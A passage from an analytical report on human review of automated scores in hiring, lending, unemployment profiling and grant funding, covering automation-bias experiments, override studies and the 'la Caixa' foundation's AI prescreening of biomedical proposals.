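The team also interviewed 13 participants who volunteered. They were happy to let AI process data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge soft qualities, and they doubted that software could grade an interview. They thought they could judge an individual case better than the software, but nobody had given them feedback, so they couldn't tell which had been right. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness.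 Reviewers with that attitude are unlikely to override a score they consider unfair if they think management supports it.

The experiment was very different from real selection. Participants saw only six characteristics on a screen, and the job was adding up numbers, which few employers hire people to do.

### Screeners who followed biased advice

Résumé screeners in an American experiment did nearly the opposite. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 online participants to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two were qualified White men and two were qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other people had rated these four men's work histories as similar in quality. The fifth man was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Participants who avoided him had to pick both candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

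Each participant did one round without AI and then three with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For the moderate level, the researchers copied the bias they had measured in three real language models. At the severe level, the AI recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. The results below are for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst.

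| AI recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Dividing the shift in participants' choices by the shift that always following the advice would have produced gives a rough group-level equivalent of the weight of advice. With severe bias towards White candidates, the result is (0.90 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.8.

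The 90 per cent figure is easy to misread because even participants who followed every recommendation also took one candidate from the other group. The figure implies that about 95 per cent of the qualified White candidates and 55 per cent of the others got an interview, an impact ratio of about 0.58. This is still a large disparity between equally qualified people.

Participants who called the software's recommendations poor still moved towards them. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 per cent on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 per cent when it went against those stereotypes. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, says in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious. The figures fit that explanation,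 since only the bias that matched stereotypes seems to have been obvious to people, but they come from an exploratory analysis.

These participants had less reason to resist the AI than a real recruiter would. They had only four minutes per round, after which the résumés disappeared. The qualified candidates were also about equally good, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the choice, and almost any cue can break a tie. Few whole applicant pools are this evenly matched, but applicants near a funding cutoff often are, and there a small influence can change who gets funded.

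The evidence is also limited because participants came from a general online panel, all the candidates were men, and only 1,526 of 2,300 rounds remained after exclusions made partly because of an error in the recommendations. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the team concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. The experiment supports this conclusion more strongly for quick screening of similar candidates than for a panel that spends a day on a shortlist.

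### Less checking as the software improves

Even a reviewer with no psychological bias can rely too much on a score, because checking it takes effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can accept the software's assessment or make the effort to find out the truth. She checks only when the chance that the software is wrong outweighs that effort.

Suppose a reviewer thinks checking an application is worth the effort only if the software has more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the software is right 75 per cent of the time, she checks every application and gets them all right. If it is right 85 per cent of the time, she stops checking, and her accuracy falls to 85 per cent. Her decisions are worse with the more accurate software, although she has acted sensibly from her own point of view.

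In Dell'Acqua's full version, the software's confidence varies from one application to the next. More precise software makes more applications look clear-cut, so the recruiter checks fewer. Accuracy first falls as the software improves, then recovers as the software approaches perfection.

In Dell'Acqua's model, checking always reveals the truth, which isn't the case for grant proposals, where one reviewer's marks have a reliability of perhaps 0.18. Extra effort probably improves a funder's accuracy much less than it improves the recruiter's in the model, so a funder loses less when reviewers make less effort.

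To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's actual test result. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, or a perfect predictor as a benchmark, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They reviewed four applications alone and eight with the AI, with feedback on their answers. The remaining 32 counted towards the results, and accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

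Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate made less accurate decisions than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate. The group with the weaker AI spent longer on the résumés and was less likely to accept its recommendations automatically. The difference came from the more experienced recruiters, perhaps because they had more skill to contribute when they paid attention.

This leaves open whether an employer should show recruiters a score at all. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, from a popular book, that recruiters with the better AI also did worse than those with none, but Dell'Acqua's abstract compares only the better AI with the worse one. His test was also unusually narrow, since real recruiters weigh many qualities and rarely learn the right answer.

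### When the software's list comes first

The largest set of data from real recruitment shows no sign of anchoring, in which people who see the software's suggestions first make choices that resemble them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each job, software suggests 100 people from a CV database, and the recruiter can read the list or skip it before doing her own search. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

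Kaya and Bogers divided women's rate of contact by men's, so 1 means parity and lower numbers mean women were under-represented. Where people hadn't stated their gender, they inferred it from first names. If recruiters had contacted the software's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.699. The ratio was 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.854 for those who read it. When recruiters read the list, the ratio was 0.791 among the people they contacted from it and 0.876 among the people they then found themselves. Seeing a list dominated by men did not lead them to search for more men, and they may even have tried to compensate.

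Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters chose when to read the suggestions, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry. The ratio also varies by field, from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing.

The software's lists can be used to check whether the jobs themselves differed, because a recruiter's decision to read a list cannot change who is on it. The ratio for all 100 suggestions was 0.659 where recruiters read the list and 0.642 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.61 where they skipped it. That gap of nearly 0.05 is at least as large as the 0.04 gap between the people contacted by the two groups of recruiters. Differences between the jobs could therefore explain the entire apparent benefit of combining people and software.

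The study also measures only gender balance. Jobindex doesn't learn who gets hired, so the figures can't show whether reading the list led to better candidates.

### Influence that recruiters do not notice

Recruiters may not be able to report how much software affects them. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) is based on interviews, held between September and December 2025, with 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. Nearly all felt that they made the hiring decisions and that AI did only minor tasks. But those tasks included filtering applicants, summarising interviews, and writing job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics.

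One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15 per cent of applicants an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control, because she was responsible and the agent followed her instructions. Another said her filtering tool's choices didn't need double-checking. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

Interviews can't show whether any decision would have gone differently without the software. The sample is also small and limited to people who used generative AI. Still, the accounts suggest an influence that the experiments didn't measure. A manager who never sees a score may still depend on software if it wrote both the questions and the summary of the answers.

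### Why the results conflict

The Joint Research Centre's participants mostly ignored the software, while the American screeners mostly copied it. The choices they faced may explain much of the difference. The European pairs differed in education, income and interview results, which gave participants other reasons to choose. The American researchers had matched their qualified candidates, and their screeners also worked under time pressure.

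People may also rely on a score more once they have seen it succeed. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew the software's accuracy and had eight practice rounds to confirm it, while the European professionals never learned how their choices turned out. This explanation remains a guess, because none of these experiments varied feedback, time pressure and the similarity of candidates separately.

Whether distrust does harm depends on whether the reviewer or the software makes better choices. In Dell'Acqua's model, distrust can only help, because it makes people check and checking always gives them the right answer. The Joint Research Centre's participants distrusted software that would have chosen better than most of them did, and they lost money as a result. Reviewers' willingness to override a score therefore doesn't show whether overriding it improves selection.

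None of these experiments involved grant reviewers, who read longer documents than résumé screeners do and usually know the subject. That should make them harder to sway. But they disagree with one another so much that many may be unsure of their own marks, which would give them more reason to rely on the score.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The remedy with the best experimental support is changing the software rather than the reviewer. When the Joint Research Centre randomly assigned participants to fair or generic software, the fair version removed the gender bias in their choices but not the nationality bias.

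An organisation can ask reviewers to submit a mark before they see the automated score. If its formula uses that first mark, the score cannot have influenced it. None of the experiments tested whether judging first makes a later, revised mark more independent, but an organisation that allows revisions would have both marks and could calculate each reviewer's weight of advice, which is how far they moved towards the score. Judging first does not protect independence if reviewers base their first mark on a summary that software wrote.

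**Time.** When recruiters at Jobindex worked without the software's list, women's ratio rose from 0.687 among the people in their search results to 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that more deliberation made the choices fairer. But recruiters also knew more about candidates by the time they contacted them, and that information may have mattered more than the time. Dell'Acqua's more accurate group spent longer on each résumé, but they did so in response to the weaker AI. No one in these studies randomly assigned some reviewers more time.

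Before screening résumés, some participants in Wilson and colleagues' study took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants were about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. The overall interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The result concerns stereotypes about jobs, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI.

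The Joint Research Centre showed every group with software how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so its experiment can't show how people would have responded without that explanation. It also warned one group that its software could discriminate, but that group followed the software as readily as the others did. Wilson and colleagues review earlier research in which explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance, particularly on hard tasks, but the effect depended on the type of explanation. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted practical guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends such guidance, along with giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These experiments didn't test either measure.

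A funder could add a few dummy applications with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the reviewers correct. The closest thing to a trial of this is the American experiment, which included an unqualified candidate whom participants selected in 15 per cent of rounds. The AI never recommended him, so his inclusion tested participants' attention but not their willingness to contradict the software. Recommending him would have tested both. Dell'Acqua's results give some reason to think that visible errors keep people alert, but his recruiters knew the error rate in advance. Dummies are safer than altered scores on live applications, because a real applicant could lose a grant if nobody caught the error.

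**Hiding the score from some reviewers** keeps it from influencing their marks and lets a funder measure its effect on those who see it. For each application, the funder shows the score to one randomly chosen reviewer and hides it from another. If the score influences reviewers, the first reviewer's mark will tend to be higher than the second's when the score is high, and lower when the score is low. If it has no influence, the difference between their marks should be unrelated to the score.

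A programme with 400 applications would probably be large enough for this test. Suppose the automated scores and the reviewers' marks have the same spread and are uncorrelated, and that individual reviewers' marks correlate at 0.18 with one another. The funder could then estimate the pull with a standard error of about 0.06, and could probably distinguish a true pull of 0.2 from chance. With 50 applications, the standard error would be about 0.16, and the funder could easily miss a pull of that size.

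## Whether overriding the score improves decisions

A reviewer who forms her own opinion instead of deferring to the score can still choose worse applicants than the software would have. Her overrides improve decisions only if she knows something relevant that the score doesn't reflect and uses it to correct more errors than she introduces.

### When an override helps

Suppose software recommends accepting or rejecting each of 1,000 applications and is right about 900 of them. A reviewer checks every recommendation. She overrides 40 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones.

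| | Score was right | Score was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | 855 correct decisions | 60 errors remain |
| Reviewer overrides it | 45 new errors | 40 errors corrected |

The reviewer and the software together get 895 decisions right, five fewer than the software alone. She has some skill, since she is eight times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. But right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones, so most of her overrides are mistakes.

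Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones she overrides, and $m$ the share of right ones she overrides. Her overrides reduce the number of errors if $ec > (1-e)m$, or

$$\frac{c}{m}>\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

If the software is right 75 per cent of the time, a reviewer has to be more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one to improve decisions. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. A reviewer whose overrides improved decisions with an old version of the software could therefore make them worse with a more accurate version, without changing how she works.

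This treats every error as equally bad, which is often wrong. At the imaginary funder, overriding a rejection might only send the application to three reviewers. If the funder is willing to use 60 reviews to rescue one deserving proposal, it should review any rejected application with more than a 1 in 20 chance of being one. Only 10 of its 600 rejected applications deserve an award, or 1 in 60, so reviewing them all would take 180 reviews for each deserving proposal, which is too many. But overrides are worthwhile if staff can find a group in which deserving proposals are at least three times as common as among all rejected applications, even if most of that group don't deserve an award.

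### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied overrides at 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job. They could not name the job, but it resembled data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and responses to situations at work. A testing company had worked out which answers best predicted performance, and its algorithm scored each applicant green (about 48 per cent), yellow (32 per cent) or red (20 per cent). The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the scores but let them hire whomever they preferred.

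The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of the workers who had left did so within 99 days, after the firms had paid for several weeks of training. The test predicted length of stay fairly well. Workers rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Because locations introduced the test at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could also estimate the effect of using it, and they found that workers hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer.

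They then counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant while a higher-scoring applicant in the same pool was not hired. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Seven greens were passed over for that yellow, which makes seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 40, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5 per cent. Dividing by the maximum makes the rate comparable between managers with many green applicants and those with few. The average exception rate across nearly 3,700 applicant pools was 22 per cent.

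Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6 per cent shorter job tenure. They estimate that a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15 per cent longer than a firm whose managers often did (the 90th percentile). This suggests that managers did not make exceptions only when they knew better than the test, because those who made more exceptions would then have hired people who stayed longer.

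The test also helped less at locations where managers made more exceptions to it. Introducing the test lengthened tenure by about 26 per cent at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent at a location where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

### What the comparison of managers can establish

Nobody randomly assigned managers more or less freedom, so something other than bad judgement could explain the pattern. For example, the data include hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would appear to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and got similar results.

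Another possibility is that some managers had weak green applicants and were right to pass them over. To test this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and who started work in a later month. These green applicants stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer when the applicants hired first were red. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than those reds, and passed-over yellows 12 per cent longer. This is fairly strong evidence against the managers' decisions, but it covers only people who eventually got a job, and the green applicants who never did may have been worse.

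Managers might also have chosen faster workers even if they would leave sooner. Six of the firms recorded output per hour for some staff, who made up about a quarter of all hires. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, and the estimates rule out all but a very small benefit. But output was also about the same for green, yellow and red workers. The test seems to have identified people who would stay, which was useful to these firms but would be less useful to an employer that cared mainly about how well people worked.

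The study doesn't show that firms should ban exceptions. Suppose one manager makes five exceptions, all good, and another makes five equally good ones and 15 bad ones. The manager who makes more exceptions has worse hires on average, as in the data, but a ban would make the first manager's hires worse. A limit on the number of exceptions might work better than a ban or complete freedom. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel that finds conditions under which such a limit is the best policy. They also warn that restricting managers could demoralise them and waste the knowledge of those who choose well.

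The results may not carry over to grants. These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, and the jobs they hired for were simple and solitary. Hoffman and colleagues expect human judgement to be worth more for complex work. They cite Li and Agha, who found that reviewers of scientific proposals provide valuable information that CVs and other quantitative measures don't contain. This is a good reason to let reviewers overrule a score based on publication counts, but a weaker one if the score comes from a language model that has read the same proposal.

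### Overriding without extra information

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested what happens when people can change a recommendation but have no information that the software lacks. The researchers asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American school pupils had done on a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, including family background, favourite subject and career plans, and chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose almost identical estimates from the two sources and told participants that both were equally accurate on average.

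Of the 292 participants, 108 were randomly assigned to submit the estimates unchanged, and the other 184 could adjust them. All participants could earn more by being accurate, but they received no feedback on their performance during the experiment.

Letting people adjust the estimates reduced accuracy. The average error was 17.4 percentile points without adjustments and 18.0 with them. The loss was small even though participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates and the average adjustment was 6.9 points, so the helpful and harmful changes must have mostly cancelled out.

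Participants were also worse at correcting large errors, which Sele and Chugunova defined as errors of at least 26 points. They adjusted 60 per cent of the estimates with large errors, compared with 64 per cent of the others, and made smaller adjustments (9.6 points against 11.3). This is probably because the largest errors concerned pupils who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and nothing on the screen could have shown participants which pupils those were.

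Participants chose the model over the other person 66 per cent of the time when they had to submit the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. They also felt more confident in their predictions when they could make changes, although these predictions were less accurate. An employer could therefore win support for a scoring system by letting staff overrule it, but get slightly worse decisions. Participants had to take advice from one of the two sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would choose software over working alone.

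Reviewers in real selection often have information that these participants lacked, such as an interview or long experience in the field. They may also face software that is less reliable than the model in this experiment. But people may not override software well even when it is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect support from a supposed AI system affected participants' judgements of defendants in simulated criminal cases.

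### What a bank employee may know

Bank lending has clearer examples of useful knowledge beyond the score. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes interviews that the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) held with people who work in German lending. The banks feed credit bureau scores into their own traffic-light model. Green usually means approval and red means rejection. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. The front-desk staff who meet the customer normally can't change a green or red result.

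René Stephan, who advises business customers, told the researchers he had assumed the bank couldn't offer a mortgage to a couple on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process their application manually. A rule based on current income treats such a couple as poorer than they will be in a year. A person who knows why their income fell can correct for that, and can also consider property that an applicant offers as security but the model doesn't count.

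This closely fits the condition for a useful override, because the caseworker knows a specific fact that the score lacks and which way it should move the decision. An impression such as "she seemed reliable" is a much weaker reason. HIIG also reports that staff may have prejudices against people in certain life situations, and an employee with discretion to make exceptions for parents on leave can refuse to make one. The interviews explain how overrides could help, but they don't include the repayment data needed to show that overrides do help.

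### Checking overrides against later defaults

A lender can test its staff's judgement more directly than most employers or funders can, because borrowers either repay or default. Lenders distinguish between low-side overrides, in which an officer approves someone below the score cutoff, and high-side overrides, in which an officer refuses someone above it. If officers label each override with a standard reason code, such as "temporary fall in income" or "additional security", the lender can find out which kinds of exception tend to end in repayment.

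Suppose a lender expects 10 per cent of applicants just below its cutoff to default. Its officers approve 400 of them, and only 24, or 6 per cent, default. Luck alone would rarely produce so few defaults, so the officers probably chose better-than-average applicants from that group. If the lender breaks even at a default rate of 8 per cent, the result also suggests that the loans were worth making, but the gap between 6 and 8 per cent could be luck.

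The officers were deciding whether to make these loans or refuse them, so the overrides should be compared with refusing the loans. If 2 per cent of the lender's other borrowers default, the overrides look three times as bad as ordinary loans, but the officers weren't choosing between these applicants and the lender's best customers.

Sorting overrides by reason code also leaves few loans under each code. If the 400 overrides fall evenly under eight codes, each code has 50 loans. The lender would expect five of those to default if the officers had no skill. A code with three defaults and another with seven may differ only by chance. A small lender would need to use a few broad codes or wait several years to collect enough loans.

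High-side overrides are much harder to check because of the selective labels problem. A lender could test its officers' refusals by approving a random tenth of the people they wanted to refuse, though some of those loans would go bad. Without such a test, an officer who refuses too many people looks prudent, because her only visible mistakes are loans she approved.

A limit on the override rate forces officers to save their exceptions for the strongest cases. But it restricts the best-informed officer as much as the worst-informed, and it does the most harm when officers should override far more often than usual, such as when a data error gives thousands of good applicants low scores. A lender would do better to investigate unusually high override rates than to cap them.

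The lender also has to check who benefits from overrides. Suppose 500 men and 500 women have scores just below the cutoff, and officers approve 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, and the scores can't explain it if the two groups are spread evenly across the band. The reason codes might explain it if more of the men offered additional security. The lender should then ask whether officers invited the women to offer it too. People can reintroduce a bias that developers have removed, as they did with nationality in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

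A funder can do part of this by recording why a panel funds a proposal below the cutoff and comparing the finished project with those that scored just above it. But it will have far fewer cases than a lender, and no outcome as clear as a default.

### What an override rate can mean

Organisations often report the rate at which staff override the score, because it is easy to count. In the notation used earlier, this rate is $ec+(1-e)m$. It depends on the software's error rate ($e$), the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer overrides ($c$), and the share of correct ones the reviewer overrides ($m$), so very different situations can produce the same rate. The table shows three ways to get 10 overrides in 1,000 recommendations.

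| Situation | Errors in the score | Correct overrides | Errors in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate score, attentive reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Accurate score, careless reviewer | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Poor score, passive reviewer | 200 | 10 | 190 |

Poland's system for profiling unemployed people looks like the last of these. The government introduced it in 2014 to decide what help people could get from almost 350 local job centres. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by Jędrzej Niklas, software assigned each person one of three profiles using 24 pieces of information. Eight, including age, gender and disability, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview. HIIG reports that 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the first profile were close to finding work and needed little help, while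 most of the resources went to the second. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

Clerks could accept or override the software's result. Early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch indicate that they overrode it in just under 1 per cent of cases. If they had caught every error, the software would have been right about 99 per cent of the time.

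The evidence about the score makes that very hard to believe. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021) that it fell short of basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to their analysis. Poland's Supreme Audit Office also judged the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted to change it.

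Clerks had plenty of reason to disagree with the software but hardly ever did so officially. AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of guidance on when to override. It also says that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology affected how clerks supervised it. Automation bias may also have played a part, but a clerk whose manager forbids overrides will accept the score even if she is sure it is wrong.

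The official rate may also have missed some human influence. Clerks had to fit each person's spoken answers into a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that officials advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and the list from the interviewee. A clerk who wanted a different profile could therefore have picked a different answer without the software recording an override. AlgorithmWatch says that decisions were sometimes adjusted to meet the unemployed person's expectations, though it doesn't say how. Staff at a funder could similarly influence a proposal's score by rewording a summary or changing a keyword before the software scores it. To detect this, an organisation would have to log changes to the inputs as well as to the result.

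In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided what data the system could use, and the government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS, which cites the audit, says that such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were judging for themselves. The figure can't settle this because it doesn't measure how often VioGén was right.

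A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the software is bad or that reviewers are too sure of themselves, as the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study seem to have been.

Differences between reviewers are more informative if the organisation assigns their cases at random. Suppose one reviewer overrides 1 per cent of recommendations and a colleague overrides 10 per cent. Their cases are alike on average, so at least one of them is missing errors or making unnecessary changes. Comparing the results of their decisions would show who does better. Because the cases were randomly assigned, this would avoid the main doubt about Hoffman and colleagues' comparison of managers.

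An organisation can also have other people assess a random sample of the cases in which reviewers accepted the score, without showing them the score or the decision. In the table's example of a poor score and a passive reviewer, 190 of the 990 accepted recommendations are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about 38 errors. With an accurate score and an attentive reviewer, the sample would contain none. The second assessment of a grant proposal is also unreliable, so a funder would find some disagreement even if the score were perfect. It could allow for this by measuring how often two such assessments of the same proposal disagree.

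## Human checks on machine rejections at research funders

Funders that use AI often promise that people will make the final decision. The imaginary funder would keep that promise, since a panel picks all 50 winners, but nobody would read the proposals of the 600 applicants whom the software rejects. To protect them, the funder would need human review of rejections, in which a person checks each proposal the software flags for rejection and can put it back. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has done this since 2023. CRANE, a British network for cybersecurity research, reportedly did not do it in a 2026 call, and has since promised to redo the whole review.

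### How the software at "la Caixa" flags a proposal

The foundation's main biomedical programme gives grants of up to €1 million for research in Spain and Portugal. It receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds 5 to 7 per cent of them. About 200 experts score the proposals remotely, roughly 80 applicants reach an interview, and panels choose the winners. Reviewers had complained that they often received weak or immature proposals, so the foundation built software to find these before review.

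Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the foundation and its two contractors, so they are assessing their own product. The software consists of three language models specialised in biomedical text, all far smaller than the one behind ChatGPT. The developers trained each model on the full text of proposals from earlier rounds and the reviewers' scores, but left out information about the applicants and their institutions.

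Reviewers score proposals from 1 to 8. For the 2023 round, the developers sorted past proposals into a bottom class (scores below 5.54), a top class (above 6.19) and a middle class, then trained each model to predict a proposal's class from its text. The bottom and top classes are only 0.65 points apart, and reviewers disagree so much that many of the past proposals would probably have landed in a different class with different reviewers. The classes the models learned to predict therefore depended partly on which reviewers each proposal happened to get.

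The software flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In a 2022 trial with 546 proposals, at least one model put 216 of them in that class, at least two put 160 there, and all three put 116 there. The average for a single model was therefore 164, so requiring all three to agree cut the number of flags by about 29 per cent compared with using one model.

This protects a proposal that only one model wrongly flags. It protects less against errors the models share, and they probably share many, because all three were trained on the same reviewers' scores and two are versions of the same model. The foundation told its experts that the models have no criteria for quality and rely on statistical similarities between new proposals and old ones. All three could therefore flag a good proposal that resembles nothing the foundation has funded.

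### Two readers and a reasonable doubt

Two experts who have served on the programme's selection committees read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to full peer review with the others.

The developers also designed charts to show these readers how each section affected the prediction. They run the models on the full text, on each section alone, and on the text with one section left out. If a proposal's predicted quality rises without its ethics section, for example, that section lowered the prediction. The charts can point a reader to a section but don't show what is wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider this lack of explanation the system's main limitation.

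The readers know that the software has flagged the proposals they read. At a workshop after the 2022 trial, they said that this could stop them from approaching a proposal neutrally, and discussed not being told. The foundation decided against that, arguing that readers who didn't know about the flag would have to assess each proposal in full, which would take as much work as ordinary review. It instead reminds readers that reinstating a weak proposal adds a few reviews, while rejecting a good one loses a project. The reminder is sensible, but the foundation doesn't report testing whether it is enough to overcome automation bias.

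In the 2022 trial, the foundation ran the software alongside its normal selection process, and every proposal went to peer review whatever the software or the readers concluded. This makes the readers' mistakes unusually easy to see and largely removes the selective labels problem, at least for that round. The readers judged the 216 proposals with at least one flag and 13 with none, and they knew they were seeing both kinds.

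The readers would have rejected two proposals that went on to win grants. The software had flagged one of them. The other was among the 13 without a flag, so the models were not solely responsible for that mistake, although knowing that most of the pile had flags may have influenced the readers. Both projects were very different from those that usually win. Years on the selection committees had taught the readers roughly what the models had learned about typical winners, and this may have made them more likely to reject unusual projects.

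### What a 38 per cent reinstatement rate shows

Readers have reinstated a growing share of the flagged proposals.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by all three models | Reinstated | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 |

In 2025 the foundation sent the remaining 638 proposals to peer review and funded 34. Its own paper predates that round, so the 2025 figures come from a Nature news report excerpted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The numbers add up. The software flagged about one in six applications, and the foundation rejected about one in nine after the readers' check. Science|Business also gives the one-in-six figure, but describes it as the share that the software screened out.

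The foundation's paper describes training the models on past proposals from all three score classes, while the excerpt describes them as trained on successful applications. The paper is the better source on this point. The difference matters because a model trained only on successful applications would have no examples of the weak proposals it was supposed to find.

A reinstatement rate of 38 per cent shows that the readers did not simply approve whatever the software recommended. Polish job-centre clerks, by comparison, officially overrode their software in less than 1 per cent of cases. But the foundation's rule pushes the rate up, because a single doubt is enough. If each reader doubts a share $d$ of the flags and the two judge independently, the share they reinstate is

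$$1-(1-d)^2.$$

This equals 0.38 when $d$ is about 0.21, so each reader may have agreed with the software on nearly four out of five flagged proposals.

Readers reinstate a flagged proposal if they have any reasonable doubt about the models' prediction that it will score badly, so the rate also doesn't show that the software was wrong about 38 per cent of its flags. The earlier rounds suggest that most reinstated proposals were weak. Of the 65 that readers reinstated in 2022 and 2023 combined, one reached an interview and none won. Among 65 typical applications, about ten would have reached an interview and three or four would have won.

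In the two rounds with published outcomes, no proposal that the readers reinstated won funding, and they would have rejected the one flagged proposal known to have won. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that the results highlight the readers' importance in rescuing wrongly flagged proposals. The results don't yet support that, though it is a reasonable hope. The check could still be worthwhile, because reinstating a proposal adds only three or four reviews, and 65 cases may be too few to include the occasional winner.

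The 2025 counts do not show how many of the 46 reinstated proposals won grants. Two or three would have won at the average rate for reviewed proposals, but probably none did if they were like those reinstated in earlier rounds. Their results would help the foundation judge its readers' doubts, but wouldn't show how many of the 76 rejected proposals deserved a grant. About four of the 76 would have won if they were typical, or closer to one if they resembled the 86 that the foundation would have rejected in the trial.

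Bouzón-Arnáiz, speaking for the foundation in the Nature report, said it was removing proposals "that have no chance of being finally selected". The trial suggests that their chance is small but not zero. The foundation would have to send some rejected proposals to peer review to estimate that chance for later rounds.

The savings are modest as well. Under the 2025 rules, three or four experts review each proposal, so rejecting 76 avoided 228 to 304 reviews, or about 11 per cent of the total, but the foundation needed 244 shorter readings of the flagged proposals. Many of the experts at the workshop doubted that this was worth the effort and suggested a lottery among proposals that pass the first screening. The foundation replied that a quick reading takes far less effort than a review and that other funders with larger programmes could save more. It ruled out a lottery at that stage because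 about 30 per cent of the proposals reaching reviewers were still immature.

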